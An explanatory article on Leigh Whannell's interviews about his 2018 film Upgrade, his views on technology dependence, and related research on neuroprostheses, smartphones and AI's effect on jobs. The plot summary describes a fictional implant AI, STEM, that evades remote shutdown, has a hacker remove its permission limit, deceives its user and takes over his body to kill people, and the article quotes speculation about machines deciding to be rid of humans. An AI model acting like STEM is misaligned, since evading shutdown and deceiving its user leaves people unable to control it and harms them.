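# What Leigh Whannell said about AI and dependence on technology in his Upgrade interviews

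## The film and where Whannell said the idea came from

Leigh Whannell is an Australian screenwriter, director and actor, born in Melbourne in 1977. He and James Wan, a director he met at film school, created two long-running horror series, Saw (from 2004) and Insidious (from 2010). Upgrade (2018), a science-fiction thriller about a man with an artificial intelligence in his spine, was the second film he directed and the first outside those series. Most of what he has said about AI and dependence on devices comes from interviews he gave to promote Upgrade during its release. In several of their questions, interviewers assumed that technology alarmed him.

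### The plot

The story begins in 2046. Grey Trace (Logan Marshall-Green) is a mechanic who distrusts computers and restores vintage cars for rich clients in a world of self-driving ones. His wife Asha works for a company that builds machine enhancements for the human body. They deliver a car to Eron Keen, a reclusive young inventor, who shows them a chip called STEM that can run a person's motor functions. On the drive home, their self-driving car goes out of control and crashes. Four attackers murder Asha and shoot Grey through the spinal cord, which leaves him paralysed in all four limbs. Months later, after a suicide attempt, he accepts Eron's offer of the implant on condition that he keeps it secret. The chip lets him walk again, then starts talking in his head and offers to help him find the killers.

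From there the film is a revenge story in which Grey gradually loses control of his body. In the first fight he gives STEM permission to move him, and it uses his hands to kill a man. When Eron tries to shut the chip down remotely, STEM steers Grey to a hacker, who removes the restriction so that it no longer needs his permission. By now a detective, Cortez (Betty Gabriel), is on Grey's trail. Grey learns that his attackers were hired to paralyse him so that he would need the implant, and he goes to kill Eron. Eron confesses that he has been taking orders from STEM, which wants to become human, and STEM kills him. Grey fights for control of his body, stabs himself in the hand and seems to shoot himself, then wakes in a hospital bed, able to move, with Asha alive beside him. He is imagining this, because his mind has broken under the strain, as STEM planned. The chip now has full control of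 his body, and it kills Cortez and walks out.

Upgrade premiered on 10 March 2018 at South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival in Austin, Texas. It opened in the United States on 1 June, in Australia on 14 June and in Britain on 31 August. Whannell gave interviews for the premiere and each of these releases, and a few more when the film came out on disc.

### An image, then a question

Whannell gave his fullest account of the film's origin around the American release, in Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Leigh Whannell Talks UPGRADE, Cronenberg Movies & Making Perfect Audience Moments*. He said his films start from a picture in his head, and that he can't look for ideas in the newspaper as screenwriting manuals advise. For Saw the picture was two people chained up in a bathroom, and for Upgrade it was a quadriplegic controlled by a computer. He then works backwards, asking what would have to be true for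 the picture to make sense. For Upgrade, he asked why the man was a quadriplegic and "What does the computer want?" He began his research only after the answers had become a story. "The interest in technology actually came after this image popped into my head," he said.

If this account is right, STEM's wish for a human body began as the solution to a plotting problem, before Whannell had read much about AI. A viewer could easily assume instead that he was already alarmed about AI and built the plot as a warning. The order affects how much weight to give his later remarks.

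He told the story in nearly the same order elsewhere. In The Spool's *Upgrade's Leigh Whannell on Crafting the Futuristic World*, a podcast interview from before the American opening, he said the image "appeared in my head" and his obsession with it led to the research. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Upgrade' director Leigh Whannell brings sci-fi action thrills to our tech-obsessed times* (2018), he described starting with the image, then having a "reverse-engineered" story, then reading about the technology. Speaking to Time Out in Sydney for Dent's *Leigh Whannell on Upgrade*, he went from the image to the books without mentioning the plotting. He also described the image a little more hopefully there, as a man "given the chance to walk again" who ends up "puppeteered by a computer".

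The best-known detail comes from Pollard's *Leigh Whannell*, an interview in the British magazine Starburst. Whannell said he had been sitting in his backyard when the image arrived "uncalled for, uninvited". He also described a computer that bridged the gap between brain and nerve endings and moved the man from the neck down. The interview accompanied a Blu-ray reissue dated 18 November and mentions The Invisible Man, his next film, as due the following February, so it dates from 2019. In 2018 he had told The Spool only that ideas in general may turn up in the shower or over breakfast. The backyard detail may well be true, but he supplied it about a year and a half after the other tellings, and years after the event.

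This agreement carries some weight, but less than it seems to, because it comes from one man repeatedly answering the same question on a press tour. He also gave a different answer at SXSW, where he told Wixson (2018), in *SXSW 2018 Interview*, that after finishing Insidious: Chapter 3 he wanted to make a film that was cheap enough to leave him free but felt bigger. He looked at The Terminator (1984), where the special effect is mostly Arnold Schwarzenegger walking around, and "that's how I came up with the idea for Upgrade". In London that August, he said in Tilly's *Why 'Upgrade' is Leigh Whannell's 'Terminator,' Not His 'Venom'* that it was "two things at once", and listed the wish to make a low-budget science-fiction film first and the quadriplegic second. In HEAVY Mag's *UPGRADE*, an interview for the home-video release, the two ideas arrive simultaneously.

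### The script's history

The script's history largely settles which came first. Whannell wrote the first draft at least six years before he made the film, in a Chicago hotel room in midwinter. He wrote it on spec, without a commission or a buyer. He could afford to because, as he explained in the *Upgrade* episode (2018) of the screenwriting podcast Scriptnotes, the Saw sequels gave him a yearly pay cheque and therefore time to write his own scripts. The script was titled STEM, and he intended someone else to direct it.

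In Rue Morgue's *Exclusive "UPGRADE" Interview, Pt. 1*, Whannell said that the Spierig brothers, who made the vampire film Daybreakers, developed the script, STEM, for a while before it passed to Greg McLean, who made Wolf Creek. Whannell stayed on, giving notes and thoughts. He then got the chance to direct Insidious: Chapter 3 (2015) and found that he loved the job. STEM was still unmade, so he rang McLean and asked, "Can I have my script back?" McLean agreed.

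So the script already existed before the moment when, in the version he gave Wixson, Whannell came up with the idea. The Los Angeles Times puts the budget he originally had in mind at $30 million, and the draft had robots performing the implant surgery. When he took the script back, he rewrote it to cut costs and replaced the robots with human surgeons. He told the Los Angeles Times that The Terminator inspired him while he was writing, but he seems to have used it mainly to persuade Blumhouse to make the film. Jason Blum, whose company makes films for about $5 million or less, was fond of Whannell but baffled by the script. "I don't make these movies," he said, in Whannell's impression of him for SlashFilm's *'Upgrade' Director And Cast On Making A Sci-Fi Action Movie* (2018). On Scriptnotes, Whannell recalled citing The Terminator as proof that it could be done until Blumhouse gave in.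 The budget came to around $5 million. Most likely, the image gave him the idea for the script, The Terminator helped him get the film made, and he sometimes conflated the two in short interviews.

Other people's suggestions also shaped the film's treatment of control. The Spierigs, two directors who did not direct the film, told Whannell they liked it when Grey fights against himself, and he believes the scene with the knife through the hand came from a draft he wrote for them. It is the only point at which Grey physically resists the chip, and the film's plainest picture of a man struggling for his own agency. In *Leigh Whannell Gets an Upgrade* (Whittaker, 2018), Whannell said his agent read the first draft and asked whether the hero could wear a suit to make things more visual. Whannell turned the suggestion down and kept the machine out of sight.

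Whannell showed little of the future in the film. He told The Hollywood News for the British release that he had "flirted with the idea" of a present-day setting, but settled on giving the world "just that one nudge". He did so partly because of money and partly because STEM is only a voice, which would hardly be noticed among hovercraft and walking robots.

### What he took from Kurzweil

Once he had his image, Whannell read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In conversation, Whannell usually shortened the title to "The Singularity". Kurzweil starts from the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Each generation of tools helps build the next, so progress that looks slow for decades becomes very fast. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to then merge with them. By 2045, he said on the Lex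 Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, "we'll be able to multiply our intelligence many millions fold". The singularity is his name for the point after which change is so great that nobody living before it can picture the result. Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) sums up the idea as man and machine merging "as the next stage of evolution".

Kurzweil means this as good news. An interviewee of Five Books, a book-recommendation site, called him "fantastically optimistic". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, describes his promised future without poverty or disease and quotes his 2005 book's assurance that people will "live as long as we want". Kurzweil adds that we will be funnier, sexier and better at music. He discusses dangers at some length in the book, but he doesn't count the merger itself among them, because he sees the machine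 as an enlargement of the person, with no separate purposes to worry about.

Whannell told Dent that the merger feels "very much around the corner", and he saw it as a horror writer would. He told the Los Angeles Times that robots didn't interest him, but people putting technology into their own bodies did, above all the fact "that we invite it willingly". An operating system inside the body struck him as "almost Cronenbergian", after David Cronenberg, the Canadian director of Videodrome and eXistenZ, in whose films flesh and machinery grow into each other, usually to the person's harm. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Saw' mastermind Leigh Whannell on his new sci-fi movie*, he said more generally that every vision of utopia produces "something darker" that nobody had contemplated at the start.

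The unease need not have come from the book, because Whannell had already asked what the computer wants. That question implies two parties in the body, each with its own aims, whereas Kurzweil's merger has only one. If the question is applied to Kurzweil's future, the implant becomes a separate occupant of Grey's body instead of an improvement to him. The reading seems instead to have given Whannell the sense that his picture had some connection with where technology was going.

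He also told Dent that he hadn't seen the subject covered in films before. This is hard to accept, because one of the influences he cited most often was RoboCop (1987), in which a corporation rebuilds a murdered policeman as a machine.

### Story before theme

Whannell said repeatedly at SXSW that he does not begin with a message. In The AU Review's *SXSW Interview*, he said that picking a theme and working back to a plot would be putting the cart before the horse, and that themes emerge as he writes. He told AMFM Magazine that they "seem to creep in later". He told SlashFilm that a film should satisfy its genre first, "then you can layer in thematics", and that it was great if viewers wanted to take a caution from it.

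Whannell probably let these anxieties creep into the script and also layered some in deliberately. In June he told Chicago Film (*Leigh Whannell Upgrade-s Movie Season with Inventive New Picture that Bests Hollywood*, 2018) that he had been trying to "milk anxieties out of this Alexa-driven world". He must have done this late, because Amazon launched Alexa, its voice assistant, in November 2014, some years after he wrote the first draft. He therefore added the worry about talking household gadgets, which takes up a good deal of the interviews, to a story that already worked without it.

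The fear that crept into Upgrade may have been an older one. Whannell told AMFM Magazine that he wrote Saw in his mid-twenties, when he was suffering from anxiety and going to hospitals for CAT scans, and that he saw only afterwards how much of the film was about illness and death. He then said, apparently working it out as he spoke, that his fear of technology was all there in Upgrade. His interviewer had opened by saying that he was himself terrified of technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer also prompted him, suggesting that characters in Saw, Insidious and Upgrade all surrender control. Whannell agreed and listed the fears behind the films: "serious illness, of being incapacitated, losing consciousness, losing control".

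Neither answer was spontaneous, but the second fits the origin story better. The image of a man who cannot move, and whose body something else moves for him, is primarily about incapacity and only secondarily about computers. That would explain how it could appeal to Whannell when, by his own account, he was not yet interested in the technology.

Whannell didn't claim to have foreseen how timely the film would be. He told The AU Review that people had said Saw must be a response to the torture of prisoners in Iraq, though he and Wan had written it years before the scandal. Jordan Peele likewise wrote Get Out long before anyone could read it as a film about Donald Trump's America. A script begun today may take three or four years to reach a cinema, and nobody can predict what will be timely by then. When he started writing Upgrade, Whannell said, he was less addicted to his phone and technology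 felt less constricting to him than it did by 2018. To him it was almost as if the world had "caught up to this movie that I was writing".

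## What he said people hand over to their devices

Before the Australian release, Dent told Whannell that the screenplay made him seem deeply worried by artificial intelligence. Whannell replied that he was worried more about human beings and "how much of ourselves we are giving to tech" than about AI. He said people were already "completely addicted to these little devices in our pockets", and he wondered where that was leading.

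He gave other interviewers nearly the same answer. When Birth.Movies.Death. asked whether technology terrified him, he said it didn't, but that he was "suspicious of, or scornful of" how much of ourselves we give to it. In Behind the Lens' *LEIGH WHANNELL ups the ante with UPGRADE*, an interview of 23 May 2018, he said the issue was "how much of our humanity lives in these things". It was probably a prepared line by then, but he twice used it to reject an answer an interviewer had suggested, which is some reason to think he meant it. At SXSW in March he had agreed more readily with AMFM Magazine's interviewer, who was terrified, but even there he said it was "the way we're using tech" that was scary.

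This worry is harder to dismiss than the usual one about rogue machines, because it doesn't require the machines to want anything. In Whannell's account, people hand themselves over a little at a time, each time for an immediate reward. He told Behind the Lens that "likes" give people "little hits of dopamine" and that "we get so much of our emotions from these things". He didn't draw the conclusion himself, but if giving something up feels like a reward, there is never an obvious moment to stop. He expected people's reliance to grow before it shrank, and he had no idea how they would wean themselves off. People who have accepted every earlier device are used to doing so, which would explain why, as he told the Los Angeles Times about technology in the body, "we invite it willingly".

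Whannell also told Behind the Lens that Upgrade was about "where we are right now", not potential problems 30 years away.

Whannell's words for what people lose, "ourselves" and "humanity", are vague. He came closest to describing a loss of agency when he said "We delegate so much", just after his interviewer had brought up reliance on technology and "not using your brain". He also called the phone "a drug", which conflicts with his claim, made at about the same time, that we invite technology willingly, because an addict's consent doesn't count for much. Willing users can change their minds, but if the phone is a drug, it matters who supplies it, and Whannell said little about suppliers.

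### Attention, avatars and bubbles

Whannell told The AU Review that in Los Angeles restaurants he saw people sitting across from each other, both looking at their phones. He said human eye contact and attention span were "really shrinking". Two months later, he said that on a recent trip to New York "literally every person around me" was staring into a phone, and he called it a "full-blown epidemic".

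Anyone who eats out can confirm what Whannell said about phones. But nobody can measure attention span by watching other diners, and a person absorbed in a screen is paying close attention to something. Whannell saw people withholding attention from each other. That is a real loss, and it seems to be what bothered him, since he mentioned eye contact first.

He also thought people were giving up an honest version of themselves. He told Birth.Movies.Death. that on Instagram we create "little avatars" and edit ourselves down to an ideal. The interviewer had already called Upgrade a film about avatars, which may have prompted his choice of word. He had made the same complaint more cheerfully to AMFM Magazine, saying, "Nobody puts their toenail fungus on Instagram." He gave the example of an imaginary friend, Steve, who always appears to be on the Greek Islands but hasn't been there. He thought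 virtual reality would take this further as "4D Instagram", where people could be whoever they wanted, and that they would much prefer it to ordinary life.

People have always flattered themselves in portraits and Christmas letters, but Whannell said that now "your virtual life becomes more amazing than your reality". Unlike a portrait, an online self needs constant upkeep, which takes time from the rest of a person's life. He told Birth.Movies.Death. that he didn't think the habit was dangerous, though it could lead down dangerous paths, and he told AMFM Magazine that it made him more sad than afraid.

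Whannell did call the loss of a shared view of the world scary. When the AMFM interviewer brought up the algorithms that decide which tweets reach which readers, he agreed and said that people could now "section off the world to only reflect your own viewpoint" and live in a little bubble. He added that fake news "all comes from this technology and how we've used it". "All" is too strong, because partisan newspapers did something similar in print. This worry differs from the other two because a person inside a bubble may not know that anything is missing, whereas a diner can see that his companion is on the phone and Steve knows he wasn't in Greece.

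### Cortez and the actors' phones

Whannell made Cortez, the detective in the film, the character who resists this dependence on technology. He told The AU Review that the police in Upgrade rely heavily on computers and drones, and that he wanted one officer "of the old-school mold" who reads people by looking them in the eye. He also wanted her to be "a good person" who still believes in people. Betty Gabriel, who plays her, described Cortez as a kindred spirit to Grey. She liked the lines in which the detective mentions her mother or compliments someone's haircut, because they made Cortez seem real.

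The best-known description of Cortez, "like the last human standing", came from AMFM Magazine's interviewer, who said it to Gabriel. Whannell agreed a moment later, saying this was really what he had wanted Cortez to be. The phrase fits what he had said elsewhere, but he may not have thought of her in those words while writing.

Talking to SlashFilm, he recalled a scene in which Cortez gets a no from the computer and decides to go anyway. "Your character just didn't trust the computer's conclusion," he told Gabriel. Whannell clearly admired Cortez's old-fashioned skills, but the film doesn't reward her for relying on them. By the time she catches up with Grey, STEM is in charge, and her talent for reading people doesn't help her against an AI.

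Whannell rarely got to explain a related idea in the film's design. He told Behind the Lens that he wanted all of its technology to imitate nature. He banned the "blips and bloops" of other science fiction, so when the screens come on in Grey and Asha's house, they make the sound of rushing water and birdsong. Eron has trees growing indoors and never needs to go outside. Whannell described this as digitising the natural world to experience it without stepping into it, which is similar to his complaint about Instagram.

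During rehearsal, Whannell told Gabriel and Logan Marshall-Green, who plays Grey, "Don't use your phones, use them less." Marshall-Green reported back that he had called his wife but was otherwise staying off his devices. When Whannell first spoke to Gabriel, he asked whether she hated technology, and she said yes, because social media made her anxious. She told AMFM Magazine that she hadn't owned a smartphone until 2012, though she could appreciate technology too.

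Harrison Gilbertson, who plays Eron, got the opposite instruction. Whannell sent him to stay alone for two weeks in a house down the coast from Melbourne and told him to communicate only by email. He explained to Behind the Lens that Eron "has been raised to talk with computers" and is as graceful as a concert pianist in front of one, but falls apart when he meets a person. "I like forcing actors to do these things," he told SlashFilm. He told the story in both March and May, with matching details. It is a reasonable way to prepare an actor to play someone awkward, but it shows little about what devices do to people, because two weeks without company would make most of us awkward whether or not we used email.

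### Alexa, the Tesla and other concessions

Whannell told Dent "I'm not a Luddite" and didn't claim to live like Cortez. As a screenwriter, he took his laptop everywhere, and he saw benefits in social media. He told Birth.Movies.Death. that he was no early adopter and the wrong person to program your remote, but that "my laptop is my life". He also hoped that medical technology would eradicate cancer.

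The makers of Upgrade relied on the same devices. While Whannell was in Australia preparing the shoot, Marshall-Green emailed him videos from his backyard in Los Angeles to show how Grey might move, and Whannell sent back notes ("Less Tin Man"). The camerawork that makes Grey look like a passenger in his own body came from a technique the cinematographer, Stefan Duscio, had used in a music video. He had strapped an iPhone to a performer and locked the camera's movement to it, and when Whannell saw the result he knew it was right for the film.

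He also drove a Tesla Model X, although he is no early adopter and his film's plot depends on the crash of a self-driving car. With a Los Angeles Times reporter in the passenger seat, he pulled up near Griffith Park to show off the car's self-parking, but it didn't move. "Is it parking itself?" he asked. "I don't think it is!" He suggested "The Future Has Failed" as a headline. The reporter admitted that neither of them could work out which buttons to press, so the car may have been able to park itself.

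The story Whannell told most often was about his five-year-old daughter, who thought it perfectly normal to walk into the kitchen and say, "Alexa, play the Frozen soundtrack." He told it to Birth.Movies.Death., Behind the Lens and Chicago Film in almost identical words. He told only Chicago Film that, as far as she was concerned, Alexa was "another person in the family". That was his interpretation, and a child who asks Alexa for a song may simply be using it as a voice-controlled music player.

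The story does support a different point. Whannell told Behind the Lens that what his generation grew up thinking of as science fiction is, to her, "just how we live". An adult who buys a smart speaker can remember the kitchen without one and decide whether the trade was worth it. A child born into that kitchen has nothing to compare it with, and her parents chose the device, so it makes little sense to say that she invited it willingly.

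### Dependence that gives movement back

A warning about relying on machines is little use to someone who can't lift a cup. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 42-year-old man who had lost the use of his hands in a diving accident 13 months before he joined the trial. His spinal cord injury was complete, and he couldn't bring his hands to his face, hold an object or feel anything in his hands.

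The team began by sending current through the skin of his neck to the spinal cord while he exercised. After about 35 weeks he could bend his right elbow with 86% more force than before and his left with 62% more, enough to bring both hands to his face. His hands didn't improve, so the researchers turned to electrodes they had implanted in his brain. A neural network uses signals from the motor cortex to infer whether he is trying to open or close his right hand. At first the system stimulated his forearm muscles, and in one demonstration he held his sister's hand and felt it. Some of the muscles responded too weakly to grip everyday objects, so the team built a 3D-printed brace with artificial tendons that bends two of his fingers. A sensor in the brace measures the grip, and the system lets him feel it by stimulating the part of his brain that handles touch. With the brace he fed himself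 and drank from a cup.

When the neural network controlled the brace directly, the man squeezed things too hard or too softly, so the researchers added a second AI program that continuously adjusts the force within fixed limits. He decides to take hold of something, and the software controls how hard he grips. This delegation is very close to Whannell's subject, but it lets the man do more for himself. He also kept his stronger elbows and some recovered feeling in his wrist when the system was switched off.

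Other patients have gained as much. An October 2026 review, *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery*, describes an implant that links the brain to the lower spinal cord. It restored standing, walking and stair climbing, and remained stable in home use for more than a year. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) reports on Casey Harrell, who can move almost no part of his body and now relies on an experimental brain implant to talk.

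These results partly support Whannell's remark that merging with machines felt "around the corner". He once described STEM as a computer that bridges the gap between brain and nerve endings, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their system a "double neural bypass". But their trial had one participant and took more than three years. The walking result also came from one person, according to a June 2025 review, *Advances in Neuromodulation and Digital Brain–Spinal Cord Interfaces for Spinal Cord Injury*. The review puts the risk of the skull surgery at 1–2% and warns that scarring may weaken the signal over time. Another review, *Brain-spine interface* (2026), cautions against mixing results from animals with the early ones from people. Eight years after Whannell spoke, researchers have begun to repair the damaged bodies of a handful of volunteers, but none of these trials attempted the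 merger that Kurzweil promised to healthy people.

The implants narrow Whannell's position more than they refute it. He was talking about people who give away something they have, not patients who are regaining something they lost, and he had also said that he wanted medicine to advance. But his film is about a patient. "We invite it willingly" describes the diners in Los Angeles well, but it doesn't describe Grey, who depends on the chip because his attackers made sure he would need it, not because it is convenient.

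### Smartphones as parasites

Whannell's point about the diners has better support. Rachael Brown, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, argued in a 2025 paper that smartphones can behave like parasites. Neither they nor Chandrasekaran and colleagues discuss Whannell or Upgrade.

Brown and Brooks set out the argument in an article that ScienceAlert republished. A parasite, such as the head louse, benefits from a close relationship with a host and harms it. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species, such as ours with our gut bacteria, a mutualism, and either kind can evolve into the other. Our relationship with the smartphone began as a mutualism, because the phone helped people find their way and stay in touch. Then popular apps came to serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users.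 Brown and Brooks list the harms to users as lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders.

ANU's *Smartphones* (2025) mostly discusses what a host can do about a parasite. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat the parasites off larger fish, but sometimes cheat by biting the larger fish themselves. The larger fish chase the cheats away or stop visiting, which works because they can detect the cheating and respond to it. Phone users struggle to do either. Companies don't advertise how their apps hold people's attention, and a person who does notice may still need the phone for banking or government services. People have also, in the paper's words, "ceded various cognitive tasks" to their phones, such as memory and navigation, which is close to Whannell's "we delegate so much".

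The parasite label is imperfect because a phone is not a species and has no interests of its own, so the party that benefits is a company. Brown accepts this and says that she means "some of the apps", and only "at least some of the time". According to Downes's summary, the paper treats phones as "symbiotic partners", a milder term that covers both good and bad relationships. The popular article lists the harms without weighing them against the benefits. Brown grants that the benefits are large, and told ANU Reporter to think of what phones have done for people with disabilities or diabetes.

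She also suggested that people pause while using their phones and ask "who is benefitting here?" Her question separates the cases better than Whannell's, which is about how much of ourselves we give. The man with the brain implant gives a lot, including surgical access to his brain, but he is clearly the one who benefits. Someone who scrolls past midnight gives much less and may still be getting a worse deal.

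Brown and Brooks also differ from Whannell over who is to blame. He said he was worried about human beings, and he spoke of giving and inviting, as if the cause were people's own habits. Brown and Brooks put most of the responsibility on companies that know far more about users than users know about them. If they are right, "addicted" was a better word than "willingly", and it is unsurprising that Whannell couldn't say how people would wean themselves off. Brown and Brooks doubt that individuals can reliably do it by choice. They want legal limits on addictive features and on the sale of personal data, and they cite Australia's ban on social media for under-age users as an example of the collective action required.

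## What he said about AI, automation and war

In 2018 Whannell gave two different answers about how much technology frightened him. At SXSW in March, AMFM Magazine's interviewer began by saying, "I'm terrified of technology", and explained that he heard about wearable and internet-connected devices all the time because his wife worked on them. The interviewer then asked, "Are you as terrified as the film seems you might be?" Whannell talked about how he writes, then said, "I do have a lot of fear of technology." On 2 June Birth.Movies.Death. asked, "Are you terrified of technology?" He replied, "I'm not actually terrified of technology."

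Taken literally, Whannell's March and June statements are compatible. A person can have a lot of fear without being terrified, and in March he never used the interviewer's word himself. His subject was also much the same both times, as he went on to complain about what people do with technology. But his tone changed from March, when the state of things made him "so anxious", to June, when he was only suspicious and scornful. He was probably matching the mood of a frightened interviewer in March, though by June he had also had plenty of practice answering the question.

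Whannell described his position best in Bloody Disgusting's *Leigh Whannell Makes Technology Scary Again In ‘Upgrade’* (2018), an interview from the week of the American opening. On self-driving cars he said, "I count myself as amongst the people who are excited." He said he spent far too much time driving around Los Angeles and would have loved to read instead. But he thought a person could be very keen to let the car drive and still be nervous about pressing the button. He already owned a Tesla, but he told the Los Angeles Times that the part of him in Upgrade was a "low hum of anxiety that exists under modern life".

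He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people who make horror films are usually happy, because writing down dark thoughts gets rid of them. If he was right, a frightening film is poor evidence that its maker is frightened, though AMFM's interviewer had started from that inference.

### Grey's trade

Whannell made his clearest remarks about automation to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He called Grey, a mechanic, "an analog human" in a world that had become digital and robotic, and said Grey's skills were obsolete because machines now did everything. Nobody had "set out maliciously" to do this to Grey, he said, but it had happened anyway.

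The film doesn't quite support Whannell's point, because Grey has work. Rich clients pay him to restore vintage cars, so his skill has become a luxury, much as saddlery did. That work can support only a few mechanics, so "obsolete" describes the trade better than it describes Grey.

The remark applies even if the machines aren't hostile. If a company builds cars that drive themselves and rarely break down, and people buy them because they are safer and cheaper to run, mechanics lose their work even though neither the company nor the buyers have anything against them. More obedient machines wouldn't help and might make things worse, because people would buy more of them. Grey's trade has declined this way, through many separate and reasonable decisions, whereas he loses the use of his body because STEM planned it.

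In the same interview, Whannell said that utopias produce something darker that was "never contemplated at the beginning". This is a stronger claim than the one about malice, because people can foresee an effect without intending it. It is too strong for automation. A company that automates its workshop knows it will need fewer mechanics, and people have worried about machines taking jobs since the original Luddites two centuries ago. The difference matters because a mechanic who loses his job can reasonably ask for help from the people who gain from the change if they could foresee that he would lose by it.

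Whannell was also interested in what happens when an automatic machine fails. He told Bloody Disgusting that the self-driving car was the "first toe in the water of true A.I." because for the first time a machine doing something for you could kill you. Nobody's life depends on a dishwasher, he said, but a car is "a lethal instrument". People had already been trusting automatic lifts and aircraft autopilots with their lives for decades. But a driver gives up control that a lift passenger never had, and Whannell expected people to be reluctant to do so. His interviewer replied that they were already lining up to buy the cars. Days after Whannell took the Los Angeles Times reporter out in his Tesla, another Tesla reportedly drove itself into a parked police car.

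### The jobs AI has affected by 2026

Economists can now test part of what Whannell said about work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records from ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could take over, and divided the list into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest.

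The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Total employment in that sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This is close to what Whannell described. When a company doesn't advertise a junior post, no manager has to dismiss anyone, and the person who would have got the job never finds out.

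French researchers found something similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, 8 October 2026), reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. It also reports that fewer contracts are ending, and that companies that use AI heavily don't differ significantly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% drop in junior hiring for office jobs.

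None of this closely resembles Grey's work as a mechanic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues place automotive master mechanics in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, along with plumbers and dishwashers. Supervisors of mechanics are in the second most exposed fifth, and automotive engineers are in the most exposed, with accountants, receptionists and software developers. Journal du Net also reports that jobs are easier to automate when people can more easily do them from home, and mechanics can't do work such as rebuilding a gearbox from home.

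Grey's experience should also protect him. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from manuals. Restoring old cars takes this kind of knowledge.

But the ranking measures exposure to language models, and Whannell was imagining self-driving cars and robots. Taxi drivers rank in the middle fifth, even though a self-driving car would do their whole job. A mechanic's low score is therefore very weak evidence about whether mechanics will still repair cars in 2046.

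Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the American gap either. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it has widened from 15% in about a year, and it persists when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations. AI probably explains some of it. If so, Whannell was right that people can lose out without anyone meaning them harm, but for now those people are more likely to be graduates looking for a first office job than mechanics.

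### War, Twitter and Elon Musk

Whannell talked about war in the AMFM interview, when the interviewer asked him and his actors what they were "most terrified for in the future". Logan Marshall-Green answered first, saying war. He had been watching Atlas, a walking robot that could by then do backflips, and he thought countries were killing people with technology they didn't yet understand. Whannell, who kept thinking the robot was a man in a suit, said he felt the same way and was afraid that "human beings will start the war, but the tech will finish it."

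He didn't explain what "finish" meant. He may have meant that machines would decide who wins, or that people would be unable to stop a war once their weapons were fighting it. The second reading is more alarming and fits the conversation better. It would only require people to build weapons that act faster than they can think and then get into a conflict, even if no machine hated anyone.

Earlier in the interview he had suggested how the quarrel might begin, saying that "wars are going to be started on Twitter". It was fine for a fourteen-year-old to post "you suck!", he said, but he had never seen a president do it. He didn't name anyone, but in March 2018 he almost certainly meant Donald Trump. This too was mainly a worry about people, because Twitter can spread an insult quickly around the world, but the president still has to write it.

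A few minutes later, the interviewer asked Betty Gabriel whether we were heading into a dangerous future, and she wondered what would happen when the machines "deem us irrelevant and part of the cancer". Whannell added, "Elon Musk says it's a bigger threat than North Korea."

Whannell's version of Musk's remark was accurate, if slightly milder. Musk had tweeted it seven months earlier, in August 2017, when North Korea was threatening a missile strike on Guam, and *Elon Musk* (Segarra, 2017) reported it for Fortune. He said that anyone who wasn't concerned about AI safety should be. "Vastly more risk than North Korea," he wrote, above a picture with the words "In the end the machines will win".

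Whannell repeated Musk's warning but left out the policy Musk was using the comparison to support. In a second tweet, Musk argued that governments regulate everything that endangers the public, including cars, planes, food and drugs, and that they should regulate AI too. Neither man gave a reason to think the comparison was true. Musk's view was also disputed at the time. A month before the tweet, he had called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, had publicly disagreed. Whannell didn't say whether he agreed with Musk, and the interview ended moments later.

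Gabriel said machines might turn on us because, considering what human beings are doing to the planet, "it makes logical sense to get rid of us." Whannell did not dispute this, and he gave no reason of his own in his printed interviews. He had asked what the computer wants, but only to make a plot work. He proposed no law or policy, and he did not say when any of his fears might come true. The closest he came was telling AMFM that virtual worlds people preferred to real life were "right around the corner". He may have said more to Adam Spencer, whose PodcastOne Australia episode *What's it like to terrify people?* was billed as discussing the moral implications of AI.

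These gaps matter more for a prediction that AI will turn against us, which leaves little to assess without some explanation of why it would. His remarks about work and war are easier to assess because they only assume that people will keep behaving as they already do.

### Totalitarian governments and Fisk

Whannell used his strongest language at SXSW, when he talked about totalitarian government. SlashFilm asked for the scariest science-fiction film that might also be a warning about "our tech-driven future". Marshall-Green chose Terminator 2 and Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in that series. Whannell said Terminator 2 had terrified him in high school, but he chose the film of Nineteen Eighty-Four with John Hurt, which he saw as a child before reading Orwell's book. He said he found it even more frightening as an adult, because people in North Korea really live like that, only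 because they were born there. He said the idea that governments will become more totalitarian "terrifies the hell" out of him.

Given the question, he presumably had surveillance in mind, but he didn't say how technology would help such a government. North Korea isn't a good example of that, since its rulers built their state long before smartphones existed. At the same festival, he cited the country to AMFM as a smaller threat than AI and to SlashFilm as a real example of what terrified him. He seems to have feared Orwell's future more than Skynet.

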